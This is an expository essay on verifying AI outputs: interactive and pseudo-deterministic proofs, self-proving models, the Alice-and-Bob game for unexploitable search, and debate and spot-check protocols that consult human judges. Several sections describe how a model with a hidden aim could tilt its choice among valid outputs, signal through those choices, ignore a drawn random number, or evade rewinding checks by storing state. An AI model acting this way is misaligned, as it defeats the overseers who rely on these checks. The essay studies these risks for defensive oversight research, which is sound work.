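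The client is the verifier. It has its own random labelled examples, and it finishes by either adopting a classifier or rejecting. With high probability, the client must adopt an acceptable classifier if the company is honest, and must either reject or adopt an acceptable classifier if the company cheats.

Verification takes few examples if the class is known to contain a perfect classifier. The client only has to measure the error of the proposed classifier, which takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. Learning a good classifier from scratch takes at least on the order of *d*/ε examples, where *d* measures the complexity of the class and can be arbitrarily large.

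If no classifier is perfect, a measured error of 15% could be excellent or poor, so the client needs evidence that no other rule in the class does much better. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "predict a pass for anyone who studied at least *t* hours". The company points out that 10% of students passed after studying for less than five hours, and another 10% failed after studying for more than ten. A rule with a cut-off below five hours wrongly predicts a pass for everyone in the second group, while a rule with a cut-off of five hours or more wrongly predicts a fail for everyone in the first. Every rule therefore has an error of at least 10%, and the company's rule is at most five points worse than the best.

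Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of evidence a *certificate of loss*. The client can confirm the two percentages with a small sample. For more complex classes, which join *d* such rules end to end, verification needs roughly √*d* examples and learning roughly *d*. With *d* = 10,000, the verifier needs about 100 examples instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their protocol allows up to twice the best possible error, plus ε, but they show that learning to within the same error still takes close to *d* examples.

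They also describe a protocol for cases where the company can look up the label of any input and the client has only random examples. The client sends the company a list of inputs to look up, including some whose labels the client already has. The company does not know which ones these are, so it risks being caught if it lies.

Verification does not always take far fewer examples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which it takes about as many, up to a logarithmic factor. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) later proved that verification needs at least on the order of √*d*/ε² examples.

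A certified classifier can still be wrong about 15% of students, and the certificate does not show which ones because it covers average performance. A self-proving model, by contrast, has to prove each answer separately.

### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. *Transcript Learning* starts from transcripts that each contain an output, the verifier's queries and replies that led the verifier to accept. The algorithm makes the model more likely to produce these outputs and replies.

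If the honest prover is efficient, a developer can collect transcripts by running it. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) studied proof systems in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. A developer can also work backwards, for example by choosing a timetable and then inventing clashes that it avoids. Amit and colleagues warn that models trained on such data may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

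Transcript Learning maximises *agreement*, the probability that the model's output and replies exactly match those in an example transcript for the same input and queries. The verifier accepts every example transcript, so a match guarantees acceptance, and agreement can never exceed verifiability. Amit and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows with *C*²/ε², where *C* is the maximum number of tokens the prover sends, so doubling the maximum proof length quadruples the bound. One assumption is that agreement is a concave function of the model's parameters, so training cannot get stuck on a local peak. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions generally fail for neural networks.

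*Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* doesn't require example transcripts. The model produces an output and replies to the training program, which acts as the verifier. If the verifier accepts, the algorithm makes that output and those replies more likely. Rejected attempts leave the parameters unchanged. On average, each step moves the parameters in the direction that increases verifiability fastest.

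This method is weak at the start of training because the model learns only from attempts the verifier accepts, which may be as few as one in 10,000. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest first using Transcript Learning to train a model that can prove some of its answers, then using verifier feedback to improve it. They do not prove that verifier feedback converges. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method named in *Tulu 3*, as an implementation of verifier feedback with an added penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

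### An experiment with greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both inputs. These checks prove the answer is correct because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

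Every false claim fails at least one of the two checks, so the soundness error is 0. A claim of 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212. A claim of 1 passes the division test, but no suitable pair exists for it because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The proof system has a single round, in which the model sends the pair and the verifier sends no queries.

They trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then measured verifiability on 1,000 new pairs.

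| Training | Correct | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With a soundness error of 0, every accepted answer is correct. After plain Transcript Learning, the bound β − *s* guaranteed correct answers for only 60.3% of the pairs, but the model answered 98.8% correctly, so for about 38% of the pairs it gave a correct answer without a valid proof.

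Training with verifier feedback helped but was slow. The run started from a model whose verifiability was 40% according to the paper's text and 48% according to its graph, lower than that of the model in the table. It took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this calculation, to the training transcripts worked better, and each run took about 75 minutes. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than their training transcripts showed, so they had learned more than how to carry out the steps they saw.

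Two numbers have only one greatest common divisor, so the experiment tests a function. Amit and colleagues also state that their theorems depend on the single-answer definitions. The extension to relations therefore has a precise definition and the simple bound β − *s*, but no convergence theorem or experiment.

### Example transcripts spread over many answers

Transcript Learning has a problem with relations. Amit and colleagues do not discuss it, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose the example transcripts for the school's exams are spread evenly over the 24 valid timetables. A model that always produces the same valid timetable and proves it correct has a verifiability of 1. But a randomly drawn transcript contains that timetable only one time in 24, so the model's agreement is at most 1/24, or about 4.2%.

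Varying the timetable cannot raise the model's agreement above 1/24. If the model produces each valid timetable *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its agreement is at most the sum of *p*(*y*) × 1/24 over all valid timetables. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so this sum is at most 1/24.

Raising agreement still favours valid timetables despite the ceiling, because the limit would fall to 1/48 if half of the model's timetables were invalid. But the ceiling makes the convergence theorem uninformative. The full statement of the theorem requires that some setting of the parameters achieve an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2. With examples split evenly between just two outputs for every input, agreement cannot exceed 1/2, so ε must be at least 1 and the theorem guarantees only that verifiability will be at least 0.

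The same problem can arise when the output is unique but its proof is not. For 212 and 159, the pair 4 and −5 also works, since 848 − 795 = 53. A model that sent this pair would pass the verifier but disagree with a transcript containing 1 and −1. The experiment avoided the problem because the algorithm that wrote its transcripts always returns the same pair for the same input. For the timetable, a developer could keep only transcripts for one *canonical* output, such as the valid timetable that comes first alphabetically.

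Verifier feedback does not have this limit. All 24 timetables earn the same reward, so a model that always gives a valid timetable and proves that it is valid earns the full reward, whether or not it repeats the same one.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also learns from examples of correct answers, but it maximises their likelihood instead of agreement. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximising likelihood can fail even if every example is correct. In one construction, the possible answers are 0 and 1, and there are two candidate standards: a strict one that accepts only 0 and a lenient one that accepts both. If every example shows 0, both standards remain possible. A model can then fit the examples perfectly and still answer 1 to every new question, which is wrong if the strict standard is the true one. A real network would probably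 keep answering 0, but maximising likelihood does not by itself require this.

Joshi and colleagues' method assigns a weight to each candidate standard and gives the answer accepted by standards with the greatest total weight. After seeing the example answer, it discards every standard that rejects the example and doubles the weight of every standard that accepts the example but rejects the method's answer. The total weight never grows, because the discarded standards that accepted the method's answer had at least as much total weight as the doubled ones had before doubling. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true standard, so with 1,000 candidates the method can make at most nine mistakes. An unweighted majority vote can make 499 or more.

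Some tasks are impossible to learn from examples alone but easy with a checker. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes one with three possible answers and two possible cases. In the first case, answer 1 is correct for every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the second, answers 2 and 3 are both correct for every question and 1 never is. A learner with a checker can try answer 1 once. If the checker accepts it, the learner can always answer 1, and otherwise it can always answer 2. But if the examples never show answer 1, a learner without a checker can't tell which case holds, however many examples it sees.

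Even when examples are enough, the learner may need far more examples than checker queries. If each question has at most ℓ correct answers, Hanneke and colleagues show that halving the permitted error can multiply the number of examples needed by about 2^ℓ, while the number of checker queries only roughly doubles. These results compare learning from examples with learning from a checker. They do not measure either of the training methods of Amit and colleagues. A developer using Transcript Learning also has the verifier's code, so they can test an answer that appears in none of the transcripts.

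## The model's choice among acceptable outputs

Soundness ensures that an accepted output is probably acceptable, but the model still decides which acceptable output to give. The school's original exams have 24 valid timetables, and a model that can get only valid timetables accepted can choose any of them. That choice carries log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of information, so finding out which timetable the model picked would take four or five yes-or-no questions.

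This hardly matters for one school. But suppose 300 schools with the same clashes use the same scheduling service, and the company that runs it also sells revision courses for exam D. Eight of the 24 valid timetables put D last, so a random choice would put it last at about 100 schools. If the model puts D last at all 300, every timetable still passes every check, but the company gets more time to sell courses at about 200 schools.

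An auditor who suspected this could confirm it quickly, because random choice would put D last in ten timetables out of ten only once in 59,049 attempts. Detecting a bias is harder when it is small and the auditor doesn't know what to look for. If D came last at 120 schools instead of 100, an auditor who tested a hundred properties of this kind would expect about one result that uneven by chance.

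This gap appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which outlines an argument that an AI research agent would be safe to use inside an AI company. Two models debate whether the agent's answers are correct, and the agent continues to train on the results while in use. The argument requires a *low-stakes* setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before retraining corrects them. But retraining corrects only what the reward detects. If all 24 timetables earn the same reward, a tilt towards some of them does not lower the model's reward, and its effects can keep adding up. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they may need other methods to catch "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors".

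The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the worry about a model's choice among valid answers in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He later added that the scheme he proposed there does not work.

### Proving that an answer is the canonical one

One remedy is to leave the prover no choice. For example, the users of an encryption system may all need the same parameter, such as a large prime number, which a central authority has to pick. Many primes would work, but the authority might pick one with a weakness that only it knows about. Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, point out that the users would be safe from this if the authority could prove that it "had no choice".

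*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) defines a type of proof in which every input that has an acceptable output is assigned one acceptable output as *canonical*. An honest prover must get the verifier to return this output with probability at least 2/3. With any dishonest prover, the verifier must return the canonical output or reject, again with probability at least 2/3. If no output is acceptable, the verifier must reject with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the protocol makes errors much rarer.

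A common choice of canonical output is the *lexicographically first* one, meaning the one that comes first in dictionary order. If we write a timetable as the slots of exams A, B, C and D in order, the first valid one is 1, 2, 1, 2. Exam A takes slot 1, B clashes with A and takes slot 2, C can use slot 1 again, and D takes slot 2. Because the clashes form a chain, a verifier can find this timetable without a prover.

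For arbitrary clashes, the prover must rule out every earlier timetable. It can do this one exam at a time, by showing that no valid timetable matches the proposed one on all previous exams but puts this exam in a lower slot. With forty exams and three slots, the prover needs to show at most 80 times that no such timetable exists, and claims of this kind often have no short proof.

Training on canonical transcripts, suggested earlier to help Transcript Learning, only influences which timetable the model gives. A pseudo-deterministic verifier enforces the choice by rejecting the other 23 timetables.

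### Which problems allow such proofs

Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for finding a relabelling that turns one network into another. If the networks are symmetric, several relabellings work. For example, a ring of four nodes matches another such ring in eight ways. The prover first convinces the verifier that it has described all the symmetries of one network. To do this, it goes through many pairs of networks, supplying a relabelling for each pair that is the same and playing Merlin's game for each pair that differs. All the games can run in parallel, so the number of rounds stays constant regardless of network size. The verifier then takes any relabelling the prover offers and uses the symmetries to compute the lexicographically first one.

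Timetabling with arbitrary clashes, by contrast, probably has no pseudo-deterministic proof with a constant number of rounds. Deciding whether exams fit into three slots is *NP-complete*, which means an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if any NP-complete problem had such a proof, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its third level, which most theorists think does not happen. The result applies to every way of choosing a canonical solution, so a cleverer ordering than the lexicographic one would not help.

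If the number of rounds can grow with the input, a prover can show that a solution to any NP problem is the lexicographically first one, though the prover may again need exponential time.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a problem has a constant-round proof of this kind exactly when an efficient program could solve it by asking an oracle yes-or-no questions for which both "yes" and "no" answers have constant-round proofs. Both are necessary because the program might, for example, ask for the canonical answer one binary digit at a time, and the prover must be able to prove that a digit is 0 as well as that it is 1.

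Goemans and colleagues study *doubly-efficient* versions, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster than the best known method for finding any solution. Their method combines a proof that a solution exists with proofs that no earlier solution exists. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Prover's time | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|
| Find three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero | *n*² | *n*^1.5 |
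| Find a set in one collection that overlaps every set in another, with *m* entries in total | *m*² | *m* |
| Find three linked nodes in a network of *n* whose connections have weights adding up to zero | *n*³ | about *n*^2.79 |

For a list of a million numbers, the prover takes about a trillion steps and the verifier about a billion. Goemans and colleagues also cover linear programming, where several solutions can tie for the best value. They perturb the problem slightly to single out one of the tied solutions, then use the companion problem to prove that it is optimal. With *d* variables and constraints, verification takes on the order of *d*² steps, while solving takes about *d*^2.37.

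A request for research advice lacks the exact relation and agreed ordering that all these tasks have, so a prover has no canonical answer to prove.

### What a fixed answer costs

Alphabetical order has nothing to do with quality, so the canonical answer may be a poor one among those that meet the standard.

The ordering can also favour one side. The timetable 1, 2, 1, 2 would satisfy the staff who wanted the last slot empty, but not the students who wanted no exams in consecutive slots. If the ordering put slot 3 before slot 2, the canonical timetable would be 1, 3, 1, 3, which the students would accept and the staff would reject. Whoever writes the ordering now makes the choice. This is still an improvement in one respect, because that person can publish the rule before anyone knows which exams it will apply to.

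In some tasks, people want variety. Suppose inspectors can visit 10 of a city's 100 restaurants each year, and any ten will do. A canonical choice would send them to the same ten every year, so the other 90 could neglect hygiene without being caught. Random selection gives each restaurant a 10% chance of a visit each year. Foster (2026) notes in *Do Language Models Mix?* that random audits deter tax evasion in the same way. Variety matters in research too, since a hundred teams that ask a model what to try next gain little if they all receive the same suggestion.

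The user can sometimes get variety without giving the choice back to the model. For the school, the user could draw a random number from 1 to 24 and ask for the valid timetable in that position. Eight timetables start with each slot for exam A, so number 17 is 3, 1, 2, 1, the first with A in slot 3. But when any pair of exams might clash, proving that a timetable is number 17 means counting the valid ones before it, which can be harder than finding a valid timetable.

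Another method uses a random hash function, which assigns each output a random string of *k* binary digits. The user accepts only valid outputs whose string is all zeros. On average, a one-digit hash leaves 12 of the 24 timetables and a four-digit hash leaves 1.5. The model has to try about 2ᵏ valid outputs to find one that passes, so the method works only if *k* is small, but long pieces of code might need a *k* in the thousands.

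### A game that rewards variety

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) rejects the hash method for this reason and proposes a game. The paper assumes that many outputs can satisfy a known reward and that the model must keep its average reward close to the best achievable. The model may have a second, secret reward, like the revision company's interest in exam D, or it may use its choice of outputs to pass on information. Limiting the information that the choice can carry would roughly deal with both problems, because it would also make a secret reward hard to pursue.

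Some training methods encourage variety. An entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over many outputs, and a *GFlowNet* is a model that learns to produce each solution with probability proportional to its reward. At the optimum, these methods would rule out a hidden preference. However, Pfau and Irving expect that finding the optimum is usually intractable. A model that falls short of it can increase its entropy in trivial ways, such as changing the names of variables in a program, while keeping its preference in the choices that matter.

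Their game has two players, called Alice and Bob, both of which would be AI models.

1. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that flags some outputs as "evil", and does not show it to Alice.
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If the classifier does not flag the output, Alice wins.
4. If the classifier flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and escapes his own classifier.

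The last rule stops Bob from flagging everything. Pfau and Irving argue that with unlimited computing power and a reward of either 0 or 1, the game has a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, Bob picks one high-reward output at random and flags all the others, while Alice gives every high-reward output equally often. For the timetable, Alice wins one game in 24, the most she can guarantee. If she gave one valid timetable only 1% of the time, Bob could flag everything else and cut her wins to 1%.

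Some outputs can still be bad when all are equally probable. Pfau and Irving start with the weak goal of producing bad outputs no more than half the time. To reach it, they also assume that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar visible reward. Suppose a timetable is bad if D comes last. Each of the eight bad timetables becomes a good one when D moves to the free slot among the first two, so at least half of the outputs are good, and in fact two-thirds are. The argument works here because each bad timetable has its own good partner. If five bad outputs shared one good neighbour, Alice would give a good output only one time in six.

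Pfau and Irving concede that this equilibrium is the same as the optimum for an entropy bonus, which they had already called intractable. They hope to do better by restricting Bob to classifiers defined by short prompts. Such a classifier flags an output if a language model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without. For example, the prompt "exam D comes before the last slot" would flag timetables with D last. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing from that kind of variety. The restriction works only if short prompts can pick out every harmful property.

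### Objections and replies

In the discussion below the post, a critic argued that the game could make a good model worse. If Bob can use a prompt for a harmful property, he can also use one for its opposite, and Alice has to guard against both. The timetable example supports this, since a model that always answered 1, 2, 1, 2 would never put D last, but would do so one time in three after learning to play the game at equilibrium.

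The authors replied that most prompts have nothing to do with safety, and that sampling outputs in proportion to their reward would probably give good ones nearly every time. That depends on how rare harmful outputs are among those with a high reward, and the authors' assumption implies only that harmful outputs make up no more than half of that group. They also distinguished between several levels of safety. The game might prevent a model from repeatedly serving the same hidden aim, because Alice would have to spread her choices over many conflicting aims. They doubted that it could keep the total probability of harmful outputs low when the harm is something like a backdoor in code. This limits the proposal to harms that become serious only by accumulating. For example, the revision company would lose its advantage, because D would come last at about 100 of the 300 schools, as it would by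 chance.

Another comment suggested that everything depends on how much Alice loses by playing suboptimally. If Bob can use any classifier, she loses little. She wins 4.2% of games if she varies her timetable perfectly and none if she always gives the same one. With a million acceptable outputs, the difference would be one win in a million games, far too small for training to detect. Restricting Bob makes the difference much larger in this example. If he can only choose among three prompts, one for each slot that exam D might occupy, Alice wins a third of games if she varies the slot and none if she always uses the last one. But the game then rewards her only for varying exam D's slot.

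The critic preferred to keep the model close to human behaviour. People would continue partly finished outputs as well and as safely as they could, and a second model would learn to imitate them. Training would then penalise the first model according to its *KL divergence* from the imitator, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If people put D last a third of the time, a model that always put D last would diverge by log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, on every timetable. Unlike the game, this penalty does not push a model towards harmful outputs that people would avoid.

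Pfau and Irving at first thought that this proposal shared the weaknesses of entropy bonuses, but withdrew the point after reading it more closely. They remained concerned that it would limit the model to roughly human ability and require a continuing supply of human work. They wanted a method for systems that do AI research at or above human level, and did not want to assume that human-level ability would be enough or that human work would remain available. They said they could imagine preferring the critic's method if capable people were cheaply available. It seems fair to use human imitation for work that people can do well, where it looks safer, and to use the game for work that they can't, which is its intended purpose.

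### Can models vary their answers on demand?

Pfau and Irving described a test that would convince them. Someone would train a model to write code with security flaws, then have it play the game. The method would pass if the rate of flaws returned to normal after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of flawed examples. Nobody seems to have published such a test. In its 2025 research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, UK AISI said it knew of no earlier work on a benchmark for the problem or on trials of GFlowNets, KL penalties or diversity games.

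Foster's experiments test whether models can choose at random at all. In one task, six models had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as 1/3 and 2/3. When they reasoned step by step and had no tool for drawing random numbers, they almost always chose the more likely letter. Seeing their earlier choices didn't make them choose at random. When the two letters were meant to be equally likely, all 48 of one model's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each, although chance would produce about 12.

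With a random-number tool, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, close to the error that perfect randomisation would produce in samples of this size. The models did worse in a game where they also had to work out the right probabilities. Four of the six remained predictable enough for an opponent to earn about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium, partly because some often did not use the tool. The six did not include the leading companies' strongest models, and none had trained on a game like Alice and Bob's.

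Some of this predictability may come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four fine-tuned versions at generating sequences of ten random integers. The original model repeated numbers about as often as a true random generator would, and all four fine-tuned versions were further from that rate.

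Foster recommends specifying the probabilities and supplying the random-number tool whenever the right distribution is known. This works for a cooperative model, but in the experiments each model still chose its final answer after drawing a number, so a model with a hidden aim could ignore the number it drew. If someone can number the acceptable outputs, users can prevent this by drawing the number themselves and checking that the model's answer is the matching timetable.

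## Proof systems that consult human judgment

All the proofs described so far rely on a relation written as a program. Suppose instead that a company asks a model to draft a contract with 10,000 clauses, and that a clause is acceptable if a lawyer says so. The whole contract is acceptable if the lawyer approves every clause. That rule is easy to state, but checking each clause requires asking the lawyer, because nobody has code that computes the lawyer's answers.

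### Why classical proofs need the code

Shamir's theorem on problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory rests on a protocol that rewrites the program as a polynomial. The verifier tests the prover's claims about this polynomial at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere, so a few points are enough to expose a false claim. The rewriting needs a formula for every step, and the random points mostly lie between the inputs that the program would normally receive. Human judgment has no such formula and is not defined at those points. For example, a lawyer can give an opinion on clause 7 or clause 8, but not on a point between them.

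In the terms used earlier, the lawyer is an oracle. A result about proofs *relativises* if it holds whichever oracle the computation queries. Shamir's theorem fails for some oracles, so it does not relativise. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) quotes UK AISI's view that an interactive proof result is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

No efficient verification method can work for every oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that, for some computations that query a random function, no single prover can convince a verifier who does far less work than the computation itself. This holds even if the verifier can ask follow-up questions and the proof only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

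If the lawyer would reject just one of the contract's 10,000 clauses, the contract is unacceptable, but a verifier who samples a few hundred clauses will usually miss the bad one. The prover's explanations don't help, since they could be false for any clause that the verifier doesn't put to the lawyer. But a prover can easily show that the contract is unacceptable by pointing to the bad clause, which the lawyer can confirm with one answer. The verifier would therefore gain a lot from a second prover that argued for rejection.

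### Debate about a judge's answers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such a scheme, called *debate*, in which two provers argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker verifier. In their analysis, the honest prover could use unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

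Prover A claims that the answer is "yes", and prover B disputes it. Completeness now means that if the claim is true and A is honest, the verifier must be likely to accept, whatever B does. Soundness means that if the claim is false and B is honest, the verifier must be likely to reject, whatever A does.

The protocol is simple if the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. A writes out a complete record of the computation, including the judge's answers, and B points to a step it considers wrong. The verifier checks only that step. This version uses *cross-examination*, which means questioning separate copies of a prover that cannot see each other's conversations. In a version without cross-examination, A states what the computation looked like halfway through, and B chooses the half that contains the mistake. They repeat this until one step remains, which takes 20 rounds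 for a computation of a million steps.

Human judges vary in their answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow a *stochastic* oracle. Each question has its own fixed probability of a "yes", and every answer is a new random draw. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. For one study, A estimates that a human would find such a flaw with probability 3/4.

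The provers then draw a random number together. Each asks a fresh copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 3/4, so A records the study as flawed and leaves it out. The result is uniformly random if either number is, and the fresh copies prevent a prover from choosing its number after seeing the other's.

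B can object to any estimate. The verifier then asks many human raters that one question, and A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to A's estimate of 3/4. If B never objects, the verifier accepts the computation's answer. A can win a dispute even though a quarter of the raters disagree with what it recorded, because the verifier tests A's forecast of the raters' judgments, not the study.

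### How small errors add up

A dishonest A might shift every estimate by an amount too small for the verifier to detect, and over a long computation these errors could change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that the computation outputs "yes" changes by less than *K* × δ.

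A computation that returns the judge's answer to a single question has a *K* of about 1. Now suppose a computation checks a contract of 100 clauses and outputs "yes" only if the judge approves all of them. If the judge approves each clause with probability 99%, the output is "yes" 37% of the time. Raising that probability to 99.5% raises the figure to 61%, so a change of half a percentage point per clause moves the result by 24 points. In the worst case, *K* for this computation is about 100.

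Theorem 6.2 of the paper gives these bounds for a computation of *T* steps whose questions have length *l*. The first three rows omit constant factors.

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's time | *K*² × *T* log *T* |
| Verifier's time | *K*² + *l* log *T* |
| Questions to human judges | *K*² |
| Probability of accepting a true claim | At least 3/5 |
| Probability of accepting a false claim | At most 2/5 |

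Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict cuts both error rates to roughly 1%. The number of questions to humans doesn't depend on *T*, so a much longer computation needs no more human judgment if *K* stays fixed. If *K* grows as fast as the square root of *T*, the saving disappears.

The omitted constants are large. With *K* = 1, the protocol as written puts a disputed question to a human about 20 million times, and A's estimate must be within about 1/600 of the observed share. On those figures, debate saves human effort only if the full computation would need more than 20 million human answers. A practical version would presumably allow a looser match, since about 100 answers are enough to estimate a share to within ten percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem, with different constants, in Lean, a computer proof checker.

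Debate works well for tasks that have many acceptable outputs. In another version of the protocol, A first proposes its own plan for reviewing the caffeine studies, then defends the plan and carries it out. The plan serves as a witness, and A can win with any plan that would pass a full human review.

The guarantee covers only computations with a record that people could check in full given enough time. It also depends on an honest prover that can find its opponent's mistakes. If the record doesn't have to be checkable, a dishonest prover can quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take exponential time to find. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of which is truthful.

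### Spot checks without an opponent

Chen and colleagues therefore use a single prover and restrict the computation instead. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Requiring approval of every clause is not robust, because one changed answer can reverse the result. Suppose the company accepts a contract if the lawyer approves at least 90% of the clauses. If the lawyer approves 97%, up to 7% of the answers can change without affecting the outcome. If the lawyer approves 90.1%, changing 0.2% of them can reverse it.

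Their most economical protocol for robust computations has four steps.

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing an entry later.
2. The prover shows that the computation, using the recorded answers, produces the claimed output. The answers are now ordinary data, so existing proof methods apply.
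3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the human and rejects if any answer differs from the record.

If the claimed output is wrong, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false. Suppose 1% are false. A random check misses them with probability 0.99, so 300 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The calculation is the same for a record of 10,000 answers or 10 million. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, in this case 200, which find a false answer about 87% of the time.

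The fingerprint is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that withstand provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work then grows with the size of the computation. Guan and colleagues avoid this trade-off by relying on the verifier's control of the machine that runs the model. The verifier saves the model's state just after it has computed its record, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The model therefore can't adapt its reply to one question to fit the others. This fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

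Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations with up to 67 million queries to an oracle, a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong output. These computations were probably very robust, because 76 random checks can be that reliable only if about 30% of the oracle's answers are false whenever the output is wrong. Because the verifier also does other work, it was faster than running the computation directly only for computations with more than about seven million queries.

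Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a handful of their answers doesn't mean much. A developer can also add redundancy by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But both protocols assume that the computation is robust without testing this, and Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

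For tasks that need every answer to be right, such as checking that a proposed drug passes every laboratory test, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) replaces robustness with trust in whoever answers. The laboratory digitally signs each result, and the prover shows that its record contains only signed answers, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat any tests. A physician who assesses whether someone is fit for work could sign each judgment in the same way. The signature would prove that this physician gave that answer, but not that another physician would agree.

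### What happens when judges disagree

None of these papers works through a case in which the judges hold different standards, but their definitions are precise enough to apply to one. The timetable with exams A and C in the first slot and B and D in the second meets the staff's standard, because the last slot is empty, but not the students', because some of them have exams in consecutive slots. Suppose 60% of the people at the school hold the staff's standard and 40% hold the students'. A computation that shows the timetable to one of these people, chosen at random, and returns that person's answer will return "yes" with probability 0.6.

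Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers computations that output "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the correct answer is "yes", and below 1/3 when it is "no". A probability of 0.6 falls between these thresholds, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this timetable. If A and B were both honest, A would estimate 60%, B would have no reason to object, and the verifier would accept in about 60% of debates.

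The school can close the gap by changing the computation. If it asks 101 people at random and returns the majority answer, that answer will be "yes" about 98% of the time, and the theorem applies. A debate then certifies that most people at the school would accept the timetable, but not that they are right. If 60% of them held the students' standard, the same procedure would certify the opposite answer with the same confidence. On a factual question, a misconception shared by 60% of the judges would also be returned about 98% of the time. Majority rule is also only one possible voting rule, and the proof doesn't show whether it is the right one.

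Close splits also require large panels. If 51% of people would accept the timetable, a majority of 101 people says "yes" only about 58% of the time, and raising that to 98% requires about 10,500 people. For a majority of *n* people, *K* is about 0.8√*n*. The bound on the verifier's questions grows with *K*², so it grows in proportion to panel size.

The oracle model also doesn't show why answers are split. A 60% chance of "yes" could mean that everyone wavers and says "yes" six times in ten, or that 60% of people always say "yes" and the rest always say "no". Asking the same person twice would help to tell these apart, since people who waver would repeat their answer only 52% of the time. But the oracle's answers are independent draws that don't identify who gave them, so the verifier can't distinguish the two cases.

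This matters when a computation depends on answers to several questions. Suppose the first is whether the last slot must stay empty, and the second is whether students must avoid exams in consecutive slots. Staff answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, and students answer the opposite. If a different random person answers each question, both answers are "yes" 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). Nobody at the school holds this combined standard, and no timetable meets it. B still couldn't object, because A's estimate for each question would be correct.

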